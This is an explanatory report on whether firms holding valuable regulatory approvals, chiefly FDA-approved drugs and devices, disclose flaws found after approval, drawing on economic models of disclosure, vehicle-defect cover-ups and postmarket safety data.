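# Do Firms Holding Costly Regulatory Approvals Disclose Flaws Found After Approval?

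## What does an approval give a firm, and what must the firm report afterwards?

In many industries, a firm may not sell a new product until a government agency has examined and approved it. Medicines and medical devices are the best-documented case, and in the United States the agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Tests before approval cover a limited number of patients for a limited time, so some dangers appear only once doctors use the product widely. The firm that holds the approval often learns of them first. It must by law tell the regulator, even though the news may reduce its sales, lead to lawsuits or, in the worst case, lead to the loss of its approval. This conflict raises the question of whether a valuable approval makes firms report fewer flaws, report them later or report them more honestly.

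From the late 1990s until 2019, the FDA let makers of certain devices send it quarterly summaries of injuries and malfunctions instead of individual reports. The programme eventually covered about a hundred kinds of device, including breast implants and mechanical heart valves. The FDA kept the summaries out of its public database, so surgeons and patients could not see them. Cunningham and Kao (2025), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, recount that sales representatives could make a device seem safer by ignoring the hidden events, and that many physicians and former FDA officials had never heard of the programme. After Kaiser Health News, a news service, exposed it in March 2019, the FDA closed the programme and released 6 million reports, compared with 9 million in the public database for the same years. A firm may have reasons to accept disclosure to the regulator but resist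 disclosure to the public.

### Routes to approval

"Approval" can mean any government permission a firm needs to sell a product. The FDA grants it by three main routes. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) describes the two routes for devices. The fees below come from the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* and *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*.

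| Route | Typical product | What the firm must show | Standard application fee, fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug application | A new medicine | Safety and effectiveness, from clinical trials | $4,600,753 |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | A high-risk device, such as an implantable pacemaker | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, from a clinical trial | $636,732 |
| 510(k) clearance | A moderate-risk device, such as a powered wheelchair | Substantial equivalence to a device already on the market, often from bench tests | $28,653 |

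Fees are a small part of what a firm spends to get an approval. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They point out that the main cost is the experiments that come before the decision. Estimates for a new drug, including failed candidates, range from several hundred million dollars to more than two billion. A device that needs its own clinical trial typically costs tens of millions, and a 510(k) device usually costs less.

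Most devices go through 510(k) clearance, which is cheaper than premarket approval. Dubin and colleagues found that between 2008 and 2017, the FDA cleared an average of 2,825 devices a year through 510(k) and gave premarket approval to an average of 31.

### What the holder gains

The most obvious benefit of an approval is the right to sell. The value of that right depends on how hard it is for rivals to get the same approval. A firm's approval advantage is the extra profit it earns because it holds an approval that rivals lack or would find costly to obtain.

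For drugs, part of this advantage comes from statute. For a fixed time after approval, the FDA may not approve a copy that relies on the first firm's trials: five years for a new chemical compound, three for a new use or form that needed new clinical studies, and twelve for a biologic (a medicine made in living cells, such as an antibody). If a drug treats a rare disease, the agency may not approve the same drug from another firm for that disease for seven years. Devices have no comparable exclusivity periods, but a rival to a device with premarket approval generally has to run its own trial. A rival to a device with 510(k) clearance can cite that device as the one its own product resembles, so clearance gives its holder little protection and may even help competitors.

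Premarket approval also protects a firm from many lawsuits. Charles Riegel sued the device maker Medtronic after one of its balloon catheters burst in his coronary artery. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled against him. It held that premarket approval sets federal safety requirements for the approved device, and that a 1976 statute stops states from adding different ones, even through a jury's verdict that the design or warnings were negligent. Patients can still sue under state law over conduct that also broke the FDA's rules. This exception matters for disclosure because some federal appeals courts have let patients argue that a maker failed to send the agency required reports, though others have refused. Cleared devices get much less protection, because the FDA reviews them mainly for equivalence to an older product.

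Drug makers have no such general protection. Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after an injection of Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), Wyeth argued that because the FDA had approved the drug's label, a state jury could not find the warning inadequate. The Supreme Court disagreed, in part because FDA rules let the maker of a brand-name drug strengthen a warning without waiting for the agency's permission. A drug maker that learns of a new danger and doesn't warn of it therefore runs a legal risk that a device maker with premarket approval largely avoids, at least as long as the device maker obeys the reporting rules.

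Patents and brands also raise a firm's profits, and their effects are easy to confuse with those of approval. A patent comes from a different agency, generally lasts twenty years from the filing date, and stops others from making the invention whether or not anyone has permission to sell it. A brand depends on the habits and trust of doctors and patients. A firm that lost its approval would keep its patent and brand name but could not sell the product in the United States. A profitable medicine tends to have all three protections, and bad news about its safety directly damages the brand. Evidence that firms with profitable products report late would therefore not establish that approval was the cause.

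### From the hospital to the regulator

Suppose the wire connecting a pacemaker to a patient's heart breaks, and she needs surgery to replace it. The hospital has 10 working days to report the serious injury to the maker. If she dies, the hospital must also tell the FDA. The maker must report the event to the FDA within 30 calendar days of the day any of its employees became aware of it, or within five working days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to other patients.

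The maker must report when information reasonably suggests that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if the malfunction happened again. An adverse event report therefore records a suspicion, not proof of fault, and many reports concern products with no flaw. The standard also requires the firm to use judgement, because it need not report if a physician or another qualified person reasonably concludes that the device played no part.

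Doctors and hospitals generally have no federal duty to report a suspected reaction to an ordinary prescription drug, though many voluntarily tell the maker or the FDA. The maker must report a reaction within 15 calendar days of hearing about it if the reaction is both serious and unexpected. Serious reactions include those that result in death, hospital admission, lasting disability or birth defects. A reaction is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form. Other reactions go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and yearly after that. A liver failure that the label already mentions can therefore wait for the next periodic report.

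The reports go into public databases. Drug reports long went into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), and device reports into the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE). The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. In March 2026 it launched a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, to replace FAERS immediately and MAUDE from May. The new platform publishes reports in real time, whereas FAERS was updated quarterly. The FDA also plans to route whistleblower submissions through it. The platform doesn't change firms' reporting duties, the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), but it makes the reports far easier for plaintiffs' lawyers and advocacy groups to search and compare. Filing a report therefore carries more commercial risk for a firm than before.

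Manufacturers submit about 95% of the reports in MAUDE, according to a figure that Cunningham and Kao cite. The regulator and the public therefore learn about harm from devices mostly through the descriptions, codes and dates that manufacturers supply.

### What the regulator can do, and how often it does it

After approval, the FDA can seek or order a change to a drug's label. The most serious label change is a boxed warning, a framed notice of a serious danger at the top of the label. The agency can also issue a safety communication to doctors and patients, demand further studies, or press for a recall, which means correcting or removing products already sold. Firms start most recalls themselves. The FDA sorts recalls into class I for the most dangerous problems, class II for moderate ones and class III for the least harmful. (Device risk classes run the other way, with class III the riskiest.)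 The FDA's most severe measure is to withdraw the approval. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that studied the FDA as a model for AI regulation, argues that the agency's leverage is greatest before a product enters the market and drops significantly afterwards.

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration*, followed all 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. New safety actions affected 71 of them (32%), and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. The 123 actions included 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals.

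*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (2026), by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, followed the 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 until the end of 2024. The FDA had taken at least one safety action on 130 of them (23.2%). According to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, 14.5% of the drugs received a new boxed warning, 13.8% received a safety communication, and 1.4% were withdrawn for safety reasons. Three of Downing's 222 drugs were withdrawn, which is also 1.4%. The share of drugs with any safety action was lower than in Downing's study, although the median follow-up, 12.1 years, was about as long. Whether newer drugs have safety problems less often remains unsettled. Within five years of approval, the FDA had acted on 20.7% of the drugs approved before a 2007 law widening its safety powers took effect and 14.4% of those approved afterwards,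 but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Milder consequences are much more common. *Correlates of Labeling Changes and Serious Safety Outcomes for New Molecular Entities* (Pinnow, 2016) counts every safety-related label change and reports that 202 of 278 drugs approved between late 2002 and 2014 had at least one such change or were withdrawn. Only one was withdrawn. Safety withdrawals were somewhat more common among cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports safety actions for 36 of 52 such drugs and safety withdrawals for 2.

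*US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) lists 166 drugs that left the US market between 1955 and 2026, 78 classed as withdrawn by the FDA and 88 as discontinued by their makers. When a maker stops selling a drug for business reasons, the approval generally stays valid and the drug can return with little trouble, but a drug whose approval the FDA has withdrawn needs a new submission and review. The paper's classification is rough. For example, it counts the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) among the FDA withdrawals, although its maker, Merck, took it off the market itself in 2004.

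Device recalls are more routine. Among devices that reached the market from 2008 to 2017, Dubin and colleagues found that 84 of 310 with premarket approval (27.1%) and 3,012 of 28,246 with 510(k) clearance (10.7%) had been recalled by the end of 2019. Class I recalls affected 5.2% and 0.8%, respectively. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, and the FDA more often requires studies of them after approval, so the higher recall rate does not mean that the stricter review let through worse products. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k) Pathway* later reported a recall rate of 11.4% for devices outside plastic surgery cleared from 2008 to 2023. Nearly a third of the recalled devices in Dubin's data were recalled more than once, which suggests that a first recall often leaves the product on sale.

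A firm that reports a flaw is therefore far more likely to face a new warning or a recall than to lose its approval. However, the counts cover only dangers that the FDA learned about, so they omit any flaw that a firm managed to hide. If firms hide mainly the flaws that would end an approval, the observed withdrawal rate understates the risk of withdrawal those firms would have faced by reporting.

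### Four ways of not disclosing

Underreporting means failing to report what the rules require, whatever the motive, so it includes more than lying. A firm can keep a flaw from the regulator in four ways, one of which doesn't necessarily break any reporting rule.

The firm can avoid looking for flaws. If it runs no study and asks no follow-up questions about complaints, it may never have the information that would trigger a duty to report. This may be lawful unless the FDA has ordered a study or the firm has neglected a required investigation.

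A firm can also class an event as unreportable by deciding that the device played no part in an injury or that the label already covers a reaction. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether such a decision is honest, mistaken or convenient. Vague coding of the events a firm does report has a similar effect. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people*, describes a study of summary reports in the medical journal *The BMJ*. The FDA said it had ended its summary programme in 2019, but it continued the practice through unpublished exemptions. In 57% of these reports, the maker described an event "without identified device or use problem". In another 11%, the maker wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, an error that hid nearly 12,000 events. The FDA had permitted the format, so the makers were not solely at fault.

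Late reporting is easier to measure, because many reports include both the date the firm received the information and the date the FDA received the report. But the firm supplies the first date, and disputes are often about when it actually knew.

Concealment means that a firm knows of a flaw and deliberately keeps it from the regulator. A database of submitted reports cannot show what a firm knew and chose to leave out, so proof usually has to come from internal documents or from a whistleblower, an insider who takes the matter to an authority, a court or the public.

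## Why might a valuable approval make a firm hide a flaw, or make it more honest?

Hiding a flaw helps a firm only if outsiders don't assume the worst when it says nothing. In 1981 two economists separately showed that, under certain conditions, outsiders would assume the worst, and sellers would therefore reveal everything they knew.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) described a seller with closed boxes of apples. A buyer knows that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the box held three apples, the seller could get a better price by saying "at least three", so a buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty. A buyer who hears "at least six" concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said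 so. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. Economists call this unraveling. Grossman found that it works even for a monopolist with a new or patented product, as many firms are when they have just won an approval.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion by studying what he called persuasion games, in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses what evidence to show a buyer or a regulator. The buyer or regulator assumes that anything held back is very unfavourable, so the salesman or firm discloses everything. If medical devices worked this way, a maker that found a minor fault in its pacemaker would report it quickly, because silence would lead doctors to suspect a fatal one.

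Milgrom pointed out that his result needs a strong assumption. The buyer must be able to check both each fact and the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also showed that if a buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, the seller can present only the most favourable ones.

Outsiders usually cannot check whether a firm has reported everything. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, gave what became the standard explanation of why unraveling fails. Outsiders often don't know whether a firm has any information to disclose, so a firm with bad news can stay silent and look like a firm with no news. Suppose that the makers of 10 out of 100 approved devices have discovered a serious flaw, and the other 90 have found nothing wrong and cannot prove it. If the 10 stay silent, a surgeon who hears nothing about a device puts the chance of a known flaw at 10%, not 100%,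 and may well go on using it.

Approval may make silence even safer for the firm. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models how the tests a regulator demands reduce users' uncertainty and so lead them to use more of the approved products. This confidence is part of what makes an approval valuable, but it may also give doctors and patients a reason to treat the firm's later silence as normal.

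A legal duty to report makes silence riskier, but it doesn't guarantee disclosure. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) compares disclosure rules to speed limits, which some drivers ignore, and assumes that firms weigh costs and benefits even when the law requires disclosure.

### When hiding pays

The rule below is an illustration invented for this report, with made-up numbers. It describes a firm that cares only about profit and has found a flaw after approval.

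- V is the value of the approval: the future profit that the firm would lose if the approval disappeared.
- d is the share of V that the firm expects to lose by disclosing the flaw.
- R is the cost of the remedy, such as a recall.
- p is the chance that concealment comes to light.
- c is the share of V that the firm loses if it does.
- F is the total of the fines and damages that the firm then pays.

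Disclosing costs the firm dV + R. Hiding costs nothing if nobody finds out and cV + F if somebody does, so the expected cost of hiding is p(cV + F). The firm hides the flaw if

p(cV + F) < dV + R.

The share d is an average over everything that might follow a report. Regulators rarely withdraw approvals, so for most flaws d would depend more on sales lost after a warning or recall than on the risk of losing the approval.

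Suppose d = 0.1, R = $20 million, p = 0.2 and F = $200 million. The table compares the costs for three approvals, first if exposure would destroy 30% of each approval's value and then if it would destroy 80%.

| Value of the approval (V) | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of hiding if c = 0.3 | Expected cost of hiding if c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $30 million | $46 million | $56 million |
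| $500 million | $70 million | $70 million | $120 million |
| $1 billion | $120 million | $100 million | $200 million |

With c = 0.3, the firm with the $100 million approval discloses and the firm with the $1 billion approval hides. Firms switch from disclosing to hiding at $500 million, where the two costs are equal. With c = 0.8, all three firms disclose.

The fine has less effect on the larger firm because it stays the same while V grows. A $200 million penalty is twice the value of the smallest approval in the table but only a fifth of the value of the largest. For a very valuable approval, F and R hardly matter, and the decision depends on whether pc exceeds d. In the example, d is 0.1, while pc is 0.06 if exposure destroys 30% of the approval's value and 0.16 if it destroys 80%. Each extra dollar of approval value makes hiding more attractive when pc is below d and disclosure more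 attractive when pc is above it.

A regulator could respond by raising the fine, F. With c = 0.3, the firm with the $1 billion approval would disclose only if F rose to $300 million, and a firm with a $10 billion approval only if F rose to $2.1 billion. Better detection works whatever the approval is worth. If the chance of detection, p, rose from 20% to one third, pc would equal d, and even the firm with the most valuable approval would disclose.

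Another option is to make the penalty grow with the firm's gain, but such a penalty can fail if it is too small. In *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) studied a seller who owes buyers damages if he is found to have withheld bad news. Suppose buyers overpay by $100, the chance of detection is 30%, and damages are twice the overpayment. Hiding the news then costs the seller $60 on average and leaves a profit of $40. Dye found that raising the damages, or even the chance of detection, can make the seller disclose less often, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more when he says nothing. A fine paid to the government would not raise the price this way, because buyers don't receive it.

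### Why a valuable approval might make a firm honest

Many economists would expect valuable approvals to improve behaviour, because their holders have more to lose. Klein and Leffler (1981) made the classic version of this argument in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. As Rasmusen (1989) summarises their model in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, prices stay above the cost of making another unit, and sellers keep quality high to protect future profits. A seller who cheats gains once but loses the extra profit on all later sales, so the larger that profit, the stronger the reason to stay honest. An approval that keeps rivals out and prices up would act like a large deposit that the firm forfeits if it misbehaves.

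Michael Keeley applied a similar idea to banks in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990). A bank charter is a licence to operate, and it is worth more when competition is limited. A bank that fails loses its charter, so the owners of a valuable charter have a strong reason to be careful. Keeley found that American banks with more market power held more capital and had a lower risk of default. He argued that growing competition had reduced the value of charters and so encouraged banks to take more risks. His evidence concerns risk-taking, not reporting, but the incentive is much the same.

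Both arguments work through cV in the rule, the value a firm loses when someone exposes its misconduct. They are most convincing when exposure is likely and costs the firm far more than an honest report would have. In Klein and Leffler's setting, customers learn a product's quality by using it, so cheating soon becomes obvious. Many medical harms are harder to recognise. A patient who has a heart attack while taking a painkiller can't tell whether the drug caused it, and her doctor often can't either. Fear for its reputation therefore deters a firm less from hiding this kind of flaw than from selling an infusion pump that visibly stops working.

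However, a flaw in a valuable product may be more likely to be exposed. A drug with large sales has more users, so it causes more injuries if it is dangerous, and it attracts more independent researchers and lawyers. In the example, the firm with the $1 billion approval would disclose if the chance of exposure, p, were just above 24% instead of 20%.

Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug firms also have a reason to be honest because they will need more approvals. New medicines earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable firm depends on a steady supply of new approvals. A good reputation with the regulator can improve a firm's chance of approval and shorten the wait. If the regulator catches a firm hiding a flaw in one drug, it may examine the firm's other drugs more slowly and suspiciously.

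This loss comes on top of cV, because V counts only the approval the firm already holds. Even a fairly small loss can change the firm's decision. The firm with the $1 billion approval saves $20 million by hiding the flaw. If exposure would also cost it more than $100 million in profits from later products, the one-in-five chance of that loss would outweigh the saving, and the firm would disclose.

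The argument applies best to a large firm with many products in development and is weak for a firm whose only product is nearing the end of its patent. It also requires the regulator to treat firms that report flaws better than firms that hide them. If an honest report made the regulator doubt the firm's other applications, the need for future approvals would also discourage disclosure, and a firm with an excellent reputation could have a strong reason to hide a flaw. We cannot tell from theory which effect is larger, and evidence on how disclosure varies with competition is a better guide.

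### Public investigations and hidden vehicle defects

The discussion so far has treated what a firm loses by disclosing a flaw as fixed, but in practice the loss depends on how the regulator responds to the report. *Cover-up of vehicle defects* (Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, 2020) includes that response in a model of carmakers, who also have to report safety defects in products already on sale.

Two American scandals motivated their work. Toyota knew by 2007 that some of its cars could accelerate unexpectedly, but did not tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. It recalled more than eight million vehicles in 2009 and 2010, and in 2014 it agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge. General Motors knew as early as 2004 about an ignition switch that could shut off the engine while the car was moving and stop the airbags from inflating. It recalled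 2.6 million vehicles in 2014, and the defect was eventually linked to 124 deaths. NHTSA considered a formal investigation of the switch in 2007 and 2010, but decided against it both times.

The model has five steps:

1. A car is either defective or sound. The maker receives a private warning sign, such as a cluster of warranty claims, which may be a false alarm.
2. The law requires the maker to report the warning sign, but the maker can choose to hide it.
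3. If the maker reports, the regulator decides whether to investigate immediately. It does so if the benefits to society as a whole exceed the costs.
4. If the regulator doesn't investigate immediately, complaints from drivers may lead it to investigate a real defect later. This is more likely if the defect is more harmful.
5. If an investigation confirms the defect, the maker must recall every car sold so far and compensate the victims. If the regulator also discovers that the maker hid the warning sign, the maker pays a penalty.

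A maker reports a potential defect that would do little harm, because the regulator won't investigate it and reporting removes the risk of a penalty. It also reports a very harmful one, because the regulator would probably discover it anyway. It hides potential defects in between, which are harmful enough for a report to trigger an investigation but not harmful enough to make discovery likely.

Cho and colleagues then compared two policies. NHTSA announces investigations as soon as they begin, while the British regulator keeps them confidential unless it finds a defect. In the model, some buyers avoid a car during a public investigation, and the maker loses those sales even if the car turns out to be sound. Hiding the warning sign costs the maker money only if the defect is real, so the less sure the maker is that the defect exists, the more attractive hiding becomes. Under the British policy,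 the maker's doubts don't affect this choice, because reporting and hiding both cost it money only if the defect is real. As a result, American makers in the model hide some potentially serious defects that British makers would report.

Cho and colleagues estimated the size of this effect using figures from the Toyota case. They measured a defect's seriousness by the average harm it would cause per car if it existed. In their estimates, British makers hid defects that would cause up to $112 of harm per car, while American makers hid some that would cause up to $227. The estimated harm from Toyota's defect was $125 per car, so a British maker would report such a defect, while an American maker with fairly reliable evidence of it would hide it. Some inputs were rough guesses, including a 20% chance that a later investigation would expose the cover-up, so the direction of the difference is more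 informative than the dollar amounts.

In one variation of the model, sales also fell after a recall (d in the rule above), and makers in both countries hid a larger number of serious defects. In a second, sales fell after a cover-up was exposed (c), and makers hid fewer. The main model assumes that buyers treat the announcement of an investigation as if the defect were certain. In a third variation, buyers judged the probability of a defect correctly, and the upper limit for American cover-ups fell from $227 to $165.

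Cho and colleagues suggest four ways to reduce hiding. NHTSA could finish investigations of serious defects faster, or use a colour code to show how likely a defect is. It could also keep investigations of the most harmful potential defects confidential, or announce only those that go beyond the preliminary stage, which usually lasts up to four months.

The drawback of confidentiality is that people go on buying a car that may be dangerous. In the model, total welfare is higher under the British policy for all but the most extreme defects, but total welfare includes the makers' profits. The harm to consumers alone is usually slightly greater under the British policy, except where that policy leads to an immediate investigation that would not have happened in the United States. The FDA's former programme of summary reports for devices, which may have made firms more willing to report, involved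 a similar trade-off.

There is little direct evidence that public announcements cause cover-ups. Cho and colleagues note that most of the recent high-profile cover-ups came to light in the United States rather than Britain. That fits their model, but the United States also has a much larger car market and prosecutors who have imposed very large penalties, so more cover-ups might come to light there under any policy.

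### Lawsuits after a recall

In the rule, F includes the damages that a firm pays if it hides a flaw and someone finds out. But a firm that recalls a product can also face lawsuits, which raise the cost of disclosing. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, argues that these lawsuits can deter recalls that would benefit society. Bayer had faced no lawsuits over its cholesterol drug Baycol when it withdrew the drug in 2001, even though the label already warned of the danger. Within a year, it faced close to 15,000. A recall alerts past users and their lawyers, and juries tend to see it as an admission of fault.

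Suppose that a firm has sold a million units of a harmful product and expects to sell another million. Half of the injured users will win compensation if the firm doesn't recall the product, and all of them will if it does. The firm then pays the same compensation whether it keeps selling and pays for half the injuries from two million units, or recalls the product and pays for all the injuries from one million. A recall would prevent the injuries from the second million units, but the firm would lose those sales and save nothing on compensation. The incentive to recall gets weaker the longer a product has been on the market, because more past users might sue. The firm also has less reason to study the product's risks, by the same logic.

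Ben-Shahar concludes that firms should face less liability after a recall. He thinks an existing rule in American courts could limit lawsuits after recalls. The rule bars plaintiffs from using a later safety measure as proof that the original product was defective. He also proposes that approval by a federal agency protect a firm from claims over products sold before it learned of the danger, but not over products sold afterwards.

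Premarket approval already gives device makers a broader form of this protection, so they may have less to fear from a recall than drug makers do. But the protection continues after the maker learns of a flaw, so it can reduce the damages for hiding the flaw as well as the cost of a recall. Its overall effect on disclosure is therefore unclear.

Ben-Shahar also disputes the common view that firms delay recalls simply because they are greedy for sales. A recall deprives buyers of a useful product, so society wants the firm to weigh that loss first. This argument is fair for a firm that pays for all the harm its product causes, but it doesn't justify a firm that keeps selling because it expects most victims never to learn what injured them.

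### What a profit calculation leaves out

Managers decide whether to disclose a flaw, and they may leave before anyone discovers it. The rule leaves this out because it treats the firm as a single person with a long-term plan. The firm with the $100 million approval discloses because hiding has an expected cost of $46 million and disclosing costs $30 million. But if the chance of exposure during the manager's time in the job is only 10%, the expected cost of hiding over that period falls to $23 million. A manager whose bonus depends on current profits would then prefer to hide the flaw, even though shareholders would be better off with disclosure. Personal liability, such as the risk of prison, pushes managers toward disclosure.

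But short-sighted managers do not always behave differently from far-sighted ones. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015), an earlier draft of Dye's paper on damages, compared sellers who ignored future damages with sellers who took them into account. When damages were proportional to the overpayment and not too large, both types made the same choices. The damages took back only part of the gain from hiding bad news, so even a far-sighted seller gained by hiding it.

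Knowledge inside a firm is also divided. A complaints clerk may know about three broken pacemaker wires, an engineer may know that a supplier changed the coating, and a lawyer may know about a settlement, yet none of them may realise that the product has a flaw. The FDA's reporting deadline runs from the day any employee learns of an injury, so a firm can miss it before any senior manager has to decide whether to report. Some underreporting therefore results from poor communication, and higher penalties would reduce it only if they led firms to improve their internal systems.

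Finally, some employees would report a dangerous product out of conscience, whatever the consequences for the firm, and others would refuse to sign a misleading report. Some who have spent years developing a product, though, may sincerely believe that it could not have caused the injuries blamed on it. Conscience matters even to a firm that cares only about profit, because each employee who knows about a flaw might become a whistleblower, which raises the chance of exposure.

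## Do firms avoid finding out?

Before a firm can decide whether to hide a flaw, it has to decide whether to look for one. The calculation of when hiding a flaw is profitable leaves out this choice because it starts with a firm that already knows about the flaw. If a pacemaker manufacturer decides not to test returned wires or follow patients for ten years, no internal memo can later prove that it hid the results. Not looking can therefore give the firm some of the benefits of hiding a flaw, with less risk of a penalty.

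### How a duty to report can discourage research

Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled this choice. Each firm in the model is the only seller of its product and doesn't know how harmful the product is. It can pay for a study to find out, and buyers can't see whether it has. The law either makes the firm publish whatever it learns or lets it choose whether to publish.

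Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The firm earns $100 million if buyers know it is safe, $20 million if they know it is dangerous, and $50 million if they know only the odds.

With a duty to publish, a firm that does the study earns $60 million on average. A firm that skips it earns $50 million, because buyers assume that a silent firm has done no research. The study is therefore worth up to $10 million. (It is worth something even to a firm that must publish bad news, because a firm that knows the risk can set a better price.)

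Without a duty to publish, a firm publishes good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. Buyers become suspicious of silence, so suppose a silent firm earns only $40 million. A firm that does the study then earns either $100 million or $40 million, an average of $70 million, while a firm that skips it earns $40 million. The firm would therefore pay up to $30 million for the study. If the study costs $20 million, the firm will pay for it only if the law doesn't require publication.

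Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society, because buyers make better decisions when firms must publish what they know, but firms learn more when they may keep quiet. But buyers hear about the extra research only when the results are good. In the example, a firm that can do the study for less than $10 million would publish a dangerous result under the duty, while no firm would publish one without it. The model therefore implies that some flaws will go undiscovered because firms expect to have to report them, but not that a duty to report leads to fewer reported flaws.

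These results also depend on who pays for injuries, and the example assumes that the firm pays nothing. Polinsky and Shavell reach the same conclusions under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took too little care. Firms in their model take just enough care to avoid paying. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation don't mind the risk, so bad news doesn't reduce sales and the duty to publish makes no difference. The firm still has a reason to study the risk, because it will pay for the injuries.

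American makers of devices with premarket approval are closest to the case without liability, since the approval protects them from many lawsuits. Drug makers face more lawsuits, but many victims never learn what injured them, so compensation is far from complete. Under the model, a duty to report will discourage some research by both groups. A regulator can order firms to do the research, but Polinsky and Shavell leave this option out on the grounds that the state may not know what a study would cost the firm.

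### When proof of harm brings only costs

A regulator's penalties can also discourage research, even if the firm has no way to hide what it finds. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, in *Regulation and responsible innovation* (2026), show this in a model with five steps:

1. The firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might cause. The more it spends on the investigation, the less likely it is to develop the product successfully.
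2. If the investigation succeeds, everyone learns how harmful the product is.
3. The firm launches the product. If the harm is known, the regulator either bans the product or allows it and charges a fine, which cannot exceed the firm's profit.
4. If the harm is unknown, the regulator can investigate or try to ban the product as a precaution. It can't charge a fine without proof of harm.
5. If the regulator's investigation finds nothing, it decides whether to allow the product or try to ban it.

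The regulator cares about consumers and ignores the firm's profit, so it tends to be too cautious. Figueroa and colleagues worked out which fines, powers and budgets would lead the regulator to make the best decisions for society as a whole, then asked how the firm would respond.

If the expected harm is smaller than the product's total value to consumers and the firm, the regulator should leave the product on sale while the harm is unknown. The firm then keeps its full profit as long as nobody finds any evidence. Evidence can only bring a fine or a ban, so the firm doesn't investigate.

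If the expected harm is larger than that, the regulator should ban the product unless evidence shows that the harm is acceptable. Because the regulator ignores profit, it undervalues discovering that a product could stay on sale, and it investigates too little unless the fine is as large as possible. But the maximum fine takes the firm's whole profit, so the firm gains nothing by proving its product acceptable, even though the ban seems to give it a strong reason to investigate.

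The table illustrates both cases, and one exception, for a product that would earn $100 million. The fines are invented.

| Expected harm and fine | Profit if the harm stays unknown | Profit if evidence shows the product can stay on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Modest harm, $30 million fine | $100 million | $70 million |
| Large harm, maximum fine of $100 million | $0 | $0 |
| Large harm, fine limited to $60 million | $0 | $40 million |

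The last row shows that a regulator can get the firm to investigate by banning products whose harm is unknown but leaving the firm some profit if it produces evidence. This makes the regulator's own decisions worse. In one example, the product was worth 1 unit to consumers and 1 to the firm. Accepting worse decisions to get the firm to investigate was not worthwhile at an expected harm of 1.49 units, but it was at 1.65, when the firm put 38% of its resources into investigating. If the expected harm is less than the product's value to consumers, no combination of fines, bans and budgets makes the firm investigate.

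Figueroa and colleagues had technologies such as AI and social media in mind, and the regulator in their model can act only after a product is on sale, whereas the FDA acts earlier. They note that banning every product without evidence works much like requiring approval, and can make a firm investigate more than is good for society. Their result is therefore a poor guide to what drug makers do before approval. After approval, a drug maker's position resembles the first row of the table, because the drug stays on sale while its dangers are unknown and new evidence mostly brings warnings and lost sales. But the model covers only research that competes with developing the product, so applying it to this later stage is an extrapolation.

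The model also assumes that the firm's findings become public, which rules out concealment. Figueroa and colleagues suggest that if firms could hide their findings, regulators would become more cautious. Firms might then do more research to avoid a ban, or they might do less.

### Testing before approval and learning afterwards

Before a product goes on sale, approval rules instead encourage firms to look for flaws, because a firm has to prove the product is safe before it can make any money from it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the regulator usually demands stronger evidence than the firm would want for its own purposes, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's methods more closely.

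*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) also models what happens after approval. In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and test results gradually change everyone's confidence that it is good. Suppose the regulator approves the product once confidence reaches 80%, and the firm abandons testing if confidence falls to 20%. Once the product is on sale, experience with it provides further evidence, and the regulator withdraws it if confidence falls to, say, 40%. (These percentages are invented, but in the best solution the withdrawal level lies between the other two.) Evidence that would have delayed approval may therefore be too weak to make the regulator withdraw a product already on sale.

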